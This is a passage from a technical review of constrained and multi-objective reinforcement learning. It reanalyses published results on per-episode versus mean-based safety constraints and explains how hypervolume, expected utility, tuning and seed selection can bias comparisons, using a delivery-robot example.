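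The SER agent's return is 1.1 points higher than the ESR agent's. This mismatch puts SER at a disadvantage in a comparison of violations, because higher returns generally come with more kills in this dilemma, although Singh and colleagues describe it as generous to SER. They also report an SER agent with a return of 32.9 and a worst-decile mean of 1.18, which can be used to correct roughly for the mismatch. A mixture that uses the 35.3 agent in 54 per cent of episodes and the 32.9 agent in the rest would average 34.2, matching the ESR agent's return. By my calculation from the published counts, its worst-decile mean would be about 1.9, so most of the gap between ESR and the two SER agents remains.

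The grid of weights was also so coarse that no agent in the sweep faced a penalty close to 2.5 points, which is roughly the return a kill is worth in this dilemma. The penalty is 1 point at a weight of 0.1 and 3 points at the next weight, 0.3, so killing increases the agent's total return at the first weight and reduces it at the second.

The Lagrangian agent, which also trains on a weighted sum, with a weight that the program adjusts, is a closer match to the ESR agent. Its worst-decile mean is 1.14 violations, compared with 1.04 for the ESR agent. In about 2,400 episodes, the Lagrangian agent exceeded one kill roughly 31 times and the ESR agent roughly 10 times. An agent can therefore close much of the gap between 1.04 and 2.20 without a per-episode objective.

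The Lagrangian agent may even have killed fewer creatures overall, with 1.6 violations per 1,000 steps compared with 1.7 for the ESR agent. Two tables in the paper appear to disagree about the share of episodes in which the ESR agent commits a violation, with 0.48 in one and 0.56 in the other. The second table gives 0.48 for the Lagrangian agent, so the first table probably has that figure in the wrong row. The violation rates also support 0.56. The tests covered 3 × 64 × 4,096 steps, or about 328 per completed episode, so the ESR agent's rate comes to 0.56 violations per episode. It hardly ever kills twice in an episode, so the share of episodes with a kill should be about the same.

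Singh and colleagues report a Welch test, which compares two means without assuming equal variances, with $t$ of about 5.5 for the difference between ESR and Lagrangian. Whether the published figures support this depends on what the ± signs mean. If they are standard deviations over three seeds,

$$t = \frac{1.14 - 1.04}{\sqrt{(0.07^2 + 0.03^2)/3}} \approx 2.3,$$

which isn't significant with so few seeds. If they are half-widths of 95 per cent confidence intervals, each is 4.303 standard errors, and

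$$t = \frac{4.303 \times (1.14 - 1.04)}{\sqrt{0.07^2 + 0.03^2}} \approx 5.65.$$

The same reading gives 23.6 for the comparison with SER, close to the paper's value of about 23. The ± figures must therefore be interval half-widths, and the smaller difference has a p-value of roughly 0.015, which is reasonable evidence of a small effect in one game.

Another possible explanation is that the ESR agent does better only because it sees its accumulated returns. To test this, Singh and colleagues gave the same input to agents trained on a weighted sum. One such agent, with a return of 32.5, had a worst-decile mean of 1.12, close to the 1.18 of the ordinary SER agent with a return of 32.9. The extra input alone evidently changes little near that return. But the control doesn't match the ESR agent's return of 34.2, and the study has no agent trained on the per-episode utility without the extra input.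 Such an agent might still do well, because all the agents have a recurrent network, which has memory and could learn to count kills.

The step-by-step rewards add up exactly to the episode's utility only without discounting, but the main runs used a discount factor of 0.99. Singh and colleagues estimate that this approximation lowers return on No Killing by about 3 points and leaves compliance unchanged. If so, ESR agents trained without discounting lie above the front that the other methods share, which means the game allows better results than that front.

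### The other two dilemmas

The difference in the tail is larger on Sustainability. At a mean return of about 34.5, the worst-decile mean was 1.14 for the ESR agent and 3.73 for the Lagrangian agent. The share of episodes that exceeded one violation was 10 per cent for the ESR agent and 55 per cent for the Lagrangian agent.

The two ESR figures can't both describe the pooled episodes, because if a tenth of all episodes have at least two violations, the worst-decile mean must be at least 2. The figures are compatible if Singh and colleagues calculated the worst-decile mean for each seed and then averaged the results, and one seed accounts for most of the overruns. For example, worst-decile means of 2, 0.7 and 0.7 average 1.13. One Sustainability seed did collapse, which may explain the discrepancy. Averaging over seeds can hide a bad run even when the statistic was chosen to expose bad episodes.

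Sustainability is also a weaker test of the budget. An extra unit of wood adds about 1.1 points of return and the penalty for a violation is 1, so the agent has almost no reason to use its allowance. On the means alone, the SER agent with one of the weights did better than the other agents in the same range.

Proportional Force can't test the methods, because the unconstrained agent committed so few violations (1.4 per 100,000 steps) that the constraint never binds. The dilemma did expose a fault in a second version of the ESR method, in which a small neural network learns the utility function from pairs of episodes ranked by a rule. None of the episodes available for this dilemma had more than one violation, so the network had no examples from which to learn how to rank worse ones. At a game return of 40, it rated an episode with three violations higher than an episode with one, giving them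 utilities of −21.9 and −26.2. Agents trained on it averaged 35.2, compared with 36.7 for agents trained on the written formula, and were no safer.

### When the mean is the right statistic

Singh and colleagues accept that means are appropriate when violations in different episodes offset each other. If the courier firm has an annual electricity budget, a robot that uses too much power on Monday can make up for it by using less on Tuesday, so only the average matters. The Lagrangian method is then simpler and works just as well.

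They argue that ethical harms are different because good conduct in one episode doesn't undo harm in another. This is true, but it doesn't determine which statistic to use. The mean number of bumps per round multiplied by the number of rounds is the total number of bumps, and a round without bumps doesn't reduce it. Couriers E and F each bump about 50 people in 100 rounds. If every bump matters equally, they do equal harm, and by that standard the Lagrangian agent in No Killing was probably slightly better than the ESR agent. A budget of one kill per episode also permits a kill in every episode.

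There are three reasons to look at separate episodes as well as the average. Harm may grow faster than the number of violations. For example, a wood may survive losing one extra tree a year but not ten at once. An episode may also affect only one person, as a course of treatment does, so a good result for another patient doesn't make up for a bad one. Finally, if a robot bumps into things ten times in one round, that suggests it lost control, which is a reason to withdraw it even if its average is acceptable.

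The result also depends on where an episode ends. Suppose the firm splits every delivery round into two shorter ones, and five of courier F's ten bumps fall in each half. Its worst-decile mean drops from 5 to 2.5, although it drives as before. An episode should therefore correspond to something that matters outside the software, such as a working day or a patient.

When the worst episodes matter, training can also target them directly. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that try to minimise the probability of rare, catastrophic violations caused by randomness in the environment. These methods tend to produce overly cautious agents, because fewer policies satisfy a limit on the tail than a limit on the mean. Singh and colleagues used the worst-decile mean only for evaluation, but they suggest a further comparison with an agent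 trained under a limit on it.

### Agents that need their reward after training

Most agents no longer need a reward once training ends, but an agent that observes its accumulated returns still does, as Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. Suppose the courier firm trains a robot with a budget of one bump and then sells it without the contact sensor. The robot's bump count stays at zero, so after bumping somebody it keeps driving as if it hadn't used its budget.

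Vamplew and Foale use a two-step task to illustrate the problem. The utility is the smaller of the two component returns. The first step yields (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and at the second step the agent chooses between the same two rewards. If it knows what it received, it picks the other one and always ends with (4, 4), a utility of 4. If it doesn't know, it guesses wrong half the time and gets a utility of 0 in those episodes, so its average utility is 2.

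When the real reward signal is unavailable, a model trained to predict rewards can replace it, but this may fail if the agent was trained on the real rewards. In the example, the model would predict the average of the two possible rewards, (2, 2). The agent never saw that value in training and still can't tell which reward it received, so it again averages 2. If the task also offers a route that always ends with (3, 3), an agent trained with the model's predictions can learn to take it and get 3. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training with the reward model whenever the real rewards will be unavailable after training.

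The evaluator has to test the agent with the same signal it will have in use. In a game such as Craftax, the program can always calculate that signal. If a robot's sensor will be missing or less accurate on the street, testing the robot with a perfect signal would make its worst episodes look better than they will be.

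## Comparing methods and reporting the results

Researchers often can't rank two training methods, or two policies, by their component means alone, because one may deliver more parcels while the other bumps into fewer people. They can compare such results in several ways, but most depend on a choice that can change which one ranks higher.

### Dominance between methods

One training method can dominate another just as one policy can, based on each method's mean return for each component. Anyone who judges by averages and wants more of every component will prefer the dominant method, whatever weights they use.

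One method can easily appear to dominate another by luck. If two methods are identical and the errors in their two component means are independent, one of them will score higher on both components half the time. The evaluator therefore needs good evidence for each component separately. With $d$ components, the probability of apparent dominance by chance is $2/2^d$, which is 12.5 per cent for four components and 0.2 per cent for ten. Real dominance also becomes rare as components are added, because the dominant method cannot be worse on any of them.

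Many methods produce a set of policies, so the evaluator has to compare two sets. Suppose method X produces the familiar couriers A, B and C, and method Y produces three new ones:

| Method X | Parcels | Bumps | Method Y | Parcels | Bumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | G | 18 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 5 | H | 28 | 2 |
| C | 36 | 8 | I | 32 | 4 |

Courier A dominates G, and courier I dominates B. No courier in the table dominates A, C, H or I, so the combined Pareto front has two couriers from each method.

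### Sweeping the weight

The simplest way to get a set of policies is to train a new agent for each of several weights. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues varied $\alpha$ in the mixed reward $(1-\alpha)\,r_b + \alpha\,r_c$, where $r_b$ is the task reward and $r_c$ is the number of satisfied safety constraints. Their four tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid body. They trained agents with two algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, for 30,000 episodes with five seeds.

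The two reward curves showed the trade-off already described. As $\alpha$ rose, the agent quickly attended to the constraints, and then its task reward dropped rapidly. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also plotted the average number of violations of each constraint per episode. These separate counts are needed because $r_c$ is a sum, so an agent can raise it by satisfying two easy constraints while breaking a hard one.

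Equal steps in $\alpha$ are not equal steps in the penalty. Dividing the reward by $1-\alpha$ leaves the ranking of policies unchanged and gives

$$r_b + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\, r_c.$$

The effective weight on the constraints is 1 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 4 at 0.8 and 19 at 0.95. An evenly spaced sweep of $\alpha$ therefore tests many light penalties and few heavy ones, and may skip the range where behaviour changes.

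Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tuned the algorithms on versions of the tasks without constraints or any of the other added difficulties. Those settings may suit a low $\alpha$ better than a high one, so poor tuning could account for part of the drop in task reward. The averages also don't show how many of the five seeds had few violations.

Standard evaluation methods for multi-objective reinforcement learning date from 2011, when researchers proposed measures for two classes of algorithm and a suite of test problems with known Pareto fronts. Later work has added algorithms that learn a whole set of policies in one run, shared software for testing them and several ways to score a set. The most common score comes from evolutionary optimisation, where Zitzler and Thiele introduced it in 1998.

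### Hypervolume

The *hypervolume* of a set of policies is the size of the region that the set dominates, measured from a *reference point* that represents a bad outcome. With two components it is an area. Take a reference point of 0 parcels and 10 bumps for method X. Courier A dominates a rectangle 20 parcels wide and 10 bumps high. Courier B extends this by 10 parcels at a height of 10 − 5 = 5, and courier C by another 6 at a height of 10 − 8 = 2:

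$$20 \times 10 + 10 \times 5 + 6 \times 2 = 262.$$

The same calculation for method Y gives

$$18 \times 10 + 10 \times 8 + 4 \times 6 = 284,$$

so method Y wins. If the evaluator moves the reference point to 20 bumps, each area gains a strip 10 bumps high and as wide as the method's largest delivery count. Method X gains 360 and method Y gains 320, and method X now wins by 622 to 604.

Researchers use several conventions for the reference point. Felten and colleagues suggest using an estimate of the worst possible return, such as the lowest reward at any step divided by $1-\gamma$. If the worst step has one bump and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the estimate is 100 bumps. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) describes another common choice, a point slightly worse than the worst values on the combined front. With a margin of a tenth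 of each component's range, that point is 18.4 parcels and 8.8 bumps.

| Reference point | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 parcels, 10 bumps | 262 | 284 |
| 0 parcels, 20 bumps | 622 | 604 |
| 0 parcels, 100 bumps | 3,502 | 3,164 |
| 18.4 parcels, 8.8 bumps | 56.9 | 84.5 |

A distant reference point makes differences in bumps almost irrelevant, while a close one can exclude some policies. Courier G, for example, hits nobody but adds nothing in the last row because it delivers fewer than 18.4 parcels. A reference point based on the combined front also depends on which methods are compared, so adding a third method can reverse the ranking of the first two.

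Changing a component's units can have the same effect. Suppose a round lasts 2,000 steps and the evaluator switches from bumps per round to bumps per 1,000 steps, which halves every count. If the reference point stays at 10, method X wins by 311 to 302. If the evaluator halves the reference point too, the areas are 131 and 142, half their original values, and method Y still wins. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, warn that hypervolume favours objectives with larger magnitudes. Within one task, rescaling an objective can change the ranking only if the evaluator does not rescale the reference point with it.

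The danger is greater when researchers average over tasks. Teoh and colleagues trained agents on randomly varied environments and tested them on specific ones. In three versions of a simulated running task, one algorithm had hypervolumes of 140,000, 57,000 and 93,000, so the first version would dominate an average. To prevent this, they rescale each component so that the optimal front runs from 0 to 1, place the reference point at zero, and divide the agent's hypervolume by that of the optimal front. When the optimal front is unknown, they approximate it by combining the best results of agents trained separately on each environment.

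This correction can change how algorithms rank. On a humanoid task, the algorithm CAPQL had a higher raw hypervolume than the algorithm MORL/D SB (51,400 against 48,600) but a lower normalised ratio (0.31 against 0.44). Each algorithm had five runs, and the raw figures had standard deviations of 7,900 and 10,800 respectively, so neither ranking is firmly established.

With two components, the normalised ratio also ignores the safest policy on the optimal front, which matters for ethical objectives. Suppose the combined front of couriers A, H, I and C is used in place of the optimal one. The reference point is then 20 parcels and 8 bumps, the worst values on that front. Courier A delivers exactly 20 parcels and courier C bumps exactly 8 people, so neither adds any area. Method Y gets a perfect ratio of 1, although its only courier that hits nobody delivers fewer parcels than A.

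A reference point supplied with the benchmark at least stops researchers from choosing their own. *LEMUR* (2026) uses the one supplied with Teoh and colleagues' benchmark, and compares hypervolumes only within the same environment. *APEX* (2026), on image generation, uses three reference configurations for different sets of results. In its main results, the reference is the model before further training, so the volume measures improvement over that model. But a model that gets worse on one objective adds no volume, even if it improves on all the others.

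Like the total reward, hypervolume does not show which objective improved. With the reference point at 10 bumps, method X's area rises from 262 to 282 whether courier B bumps three people instead of five or courier A delivers 24 parcels instead of 20. If courier B delivers 35 parcels and bumps six people, the area is still 262. An evaluator who reports hypervolume should therefore also plot the front.

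### Expected utility

The *expected utility* of a set answers a more practical question: how well off would users be on average if each picked the policy that suits them best? For weighted sums it is

$$\text{EU}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\max_{\pi \in S}\ w \cdot V^{\pi}\Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of policies, $V^{\pi}$ is the vector of mean component returns of policy $\pi$, and the expectation is over a distribution of weights $w$. It needs no reference point, but somebody has to choose the distribution.

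Suppose each bump subtracts $p$ parcels from a user's utility, with $p$ equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4. A user of method X picks courier C when $p$ is below 2 and courier A when it is above, for an average utility of 24 parcels. A user of method Y picks courier I when $p$ is below 2 and courier H when it is above, for an average of 25. If $p$ ranges only from 0 to 1, method X gives the higher average, 32 compared with 30.

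A plot of utility against $p$ avoids this choice. Method Y is better when avoiding a bump is worth between one and four parcels, and method X is better below one and above four. Felten and colleagues also list the *maximum utility loss*, the most a user could lose by having only one method's policies instead of the best available. In parcels, it is 4 for both methods, but users of method Y lose that much when avoiding bumps is worth nothing, and users of method X when avoiding each bump is worth two parcels. The firm would probably care more about the second case.

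Adding a policy that no weighted sum selects does not change expected utility. For example, adding courier D, with 26 parcels and four bumps, to method X raises its hypervolume from 262 to 268 but leaves its expected utility at 24. The unchanged score is correct if every user has a linear utility function. To reflect courier D's value to a firm with a hard limit of four bumps, the evaluator would have to use that firm's utility function.

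Some agents are single networks that take the weights as an input and are supposed to adapt their behaviour to them. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) argues that the usual scores don't fully capture whether they do. Suppose such an agent drives like courier C when the user asks for caution and like courier A when the user asks for speed. Its hypervolume is the same as if it had followed the requests, because hypervolume doesn't depend on which request produced which policy. The formula above doesn't detect the fault either, because it uses the best policy from the whole set.

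*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead scores the return the agent achieves when given each weight. By that measure, the disobedient courier averages 16 parcels for $p$ between 0 and 4, against 24 for an obedient one. The *Controllability* paper proposes measures based on rank correlation, which could show whether the courier bumps fewer people each time the user raises the pedestrian weight. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) adds that an agent can get a high hypervolume even if it only sometimes comes close to the ideal front, so the score doesn't show how reliably the agent responds to a single request.

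Another score, *sparsity*, measures the gaps between neighbouring policies on the front, and lower values are supposed to be better. Three nearly identical copies of courier C would have a sparsity close to zero despite offering almost no variety, so *LEMUR* reports sparsity only together with hypervolume. The ranking of real algorithms can also depend on the score. Felten and colleagues found that, on a simulated running task, one family of algorithms did better on hypervolume and expected utility, while two other algorithms did better on sparsity.

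### Choices that tilt a comparison

Researchers can favour a method without meaning to, often before the final experiment begins, for example during tuning. A learning algorithm has settings, such as its learning rate, and researchers usually try several and keep the best. If they judge by total reward at a weight of 2, the settings that produce courier A tie with those that produce courier C, and chance decides which courier the firm gets. A better rule uses the separate components, for example by picking the settings that yield the most parcels among those that average at most one bump per round.

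The number of settings tried for each method also affects the comparison. Suppose two methods are equally good, none of their settings makes any real difference, and the measured total varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of 20 settings will look about 3.7 points better than it is, and the best of three about 1.7. A researcher who tries 20 settings for a new method and three for the old one therefore gives the new method a lead of about 2 points. Felten and colleagues repeat a warning from Patterson and colleagues that researchers often tune older methods inadequately in new environments. They did not tune exhaustively for their own benchmark results, which they present as a proof of concept.

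Algorithms may also be trained for different numbers of steps. In one of Felten and colleagues' plots, the algorithm PGMORL had 5 million training steps, another had 100,000 and the rest had 200,000. PGMORL learns slowly per step but runs fast, so it looked better when they plotted another task against minutes of training. Either axis is valid, but steps matter more for a robot on real streets and minutes matter more in a fast simulator.

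Teoh and colleagues tested whether agents that had learned many trade-offs could beat a single-objective agent on its own reward. They took the best result from several of each multi-objective agent's policies, so they gave the single-objective agent the same number of runs and took its best result too.

Picking the checkpoint with the highest total reward can favour one that does more harm. With a weight of 2 on bumps, a checkpoint with 33 parcels and five bumps scores 23, while one with 24 parcels and one bump scores 22. Selecting the peak also favours methods whose results fluctuate, because a wider spread has a higher maximum. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) counts how often each method has the highest mean "peak hypervolume". If the peak is the best value during training, an erratic method can score higher on this count than a steadier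 one with the same average.

Researchers can also choose the weights after seeing the results. A supporter of method X can count a bump as half a parcel, a supporter of method Y can count it as two, and both will report a win. The researcher should therefore fix the weights beforehand or show results for the whole range. Leaving out components is even easier. If a new method makes no real difference to four independent components, and each has an even chance of appearing to improve, the probability that at least one does is 15/16, or 94 per cent, so a plot of only the improved components would nearly always show an apparent gain.

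### Selecting on some runs and reporting others

Researchers have to select settings and checkpoints, but this doesn't bias the reported results if they come from data that weren't used for the selection. Suppose ten settings all produce couriers that average two bumps per round, and the estimate for each setting has a standard error of 0.5. The best of the ten will appear to average about 1.2 bumps, but new training runs with that setting will average two.

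The evaluator can keep the two apart as follows:

1. Write down the selection rule, the weights and any limits.
2. Try the same number of settings for each method on a set of tuning seeds.
3. Choose one setting per method by the rule and stop changing it.
4. Train both methods on new seeds and report all of those runs.

If the method includes choosing a checkpoint within each run, the evaluator needs to choose it using one set of rounds and report results from another set with different starting situations. Likewise, a firm that trains 20 couriers and deploys the best should test that courier on new rounds, because its good score was partly luck.

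Felten and colleagues' plots of Pareto fronts show why it matters to label which run a front comes from. For each algorithm, they plotted the front from the run with the highest expected utility, and the caption says so. Their other plots show means over ten runs with confidence intervals. A reader who looked only at the fronts would see each algorithm's best run rather than its typical performance.

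### Stating a result about a limit

When an ethical objective has a limit fixed in advance, the evaluator should report the share of seeds that meet the limit and the task return of all seeds.

Averaging the task return over only the compliant seeds can reverse a comparison between methods. Suppose the limit is one bump into a person per round and each method has 20 seeds. With method P, five seeds comply and average 26 parcels, while the other 15 learn badly, exceed the limit and average 12. With method Q, 18 seeds comply and average 22 parcels, and the other two average 20. P has the higher average among compliant seeds, although its average over all 20 seeds is 15.5 parcels and Q's is 21.8.

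| | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds within the limit | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Parcels, compliant seeds only | 26.0 | 22.0 |
| Parcels, all seeds | 15.5 | 21.8 |

Method P looks better among compliant seeds because that comparison discards three quarters of its runs. The average over all seeds includes the violating runs, so when they deliver more parcels, they raise the method's score. Reports should therefore always give the share of compliant seeds alongside this average.

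The statement should also include the number of test rounds. A courier whose true average is exactly at the limit of one bump per round will pass or fail by chance. If its bumps are independent, 200 rounds give a standard error of about 0.07, so only couriers close to the limit are in doubt. With five rounds the standard error is about 0.45, and the share of compliant seeds would mean little.

### A reporting table

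The table below is a made-up example of a full report on two kinds of courier. The first trained with a fixed weight on bumps, and the second with a penalty that the program adjusted to keep the average at or below one bump per round. The evaluator could add standardised effect sizes, which *On Preference Coverage Collapse* calculates as the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation. They shouldn't replace the raw units, because a difference of one parcel with a standard deviation of 0.5 has an effect size of 2, while a difference of one bump with a standard deviation of 2 has an effect size of 0.5.

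| | Fixed penalty | Adjusted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels per round | 27.0 (25.6 to 28.4) | 23.5 (22.6 to 24.4) |
| Bumps per round, contact sensor | 1.4 (0.7 to 2.1) | 0.7 (0.5 to 0.9) |
| Bumps per round, overhead camera | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Weight on bumps in training | 2 | 3.8 to 6.1 at the end of training |
| Total reward at a weight of 2 | 24.2 | 22.1 |
| Seeds with at most one bump per round (limit set in advance) | 11 of 20 (34 to 74%) | 17 of 20 (64 to 95%) |
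| Worst-decile mean, all test rounds pooled | 7.1 bumps | 3.2 bumps |
| Most bumps in one test round | 15 | 8 |
| Worst checkpoint in the last quarter of training | 9.2 bumps per round; 8.8 in 200 new rounds | 4.0 bumps per round; 2.6 in 200 new rounds |
| Test episodes | 200 new rounds per seed, exploration off | Same |
| Seeds | 20, none used for tuning | Same 20 |
| Tuning | 10 settings, 3 seeds each; most parcels with at most one bump per round | Same |
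| Checkpoint tested | Last one in each run | Same |
| Intervals | 95%, across seeds; *t* for means, Wilson for shares | Same |
| Smoothing | None in this table; exponential with $b = 0.9$ in the plots, raw points shown | Same |

Neither method dominates the other, because couriers trained with the fixed penalty deliver 3.5 more parcels per round but also bump 0.7 more people. The two methods have equal total reward if one bump is weighted as 3.5/0.7 = 5 parcels. At the training weight of 2, the fixed penalty has the higher total reward, although nine of its 20 couriers break the firm's limit.
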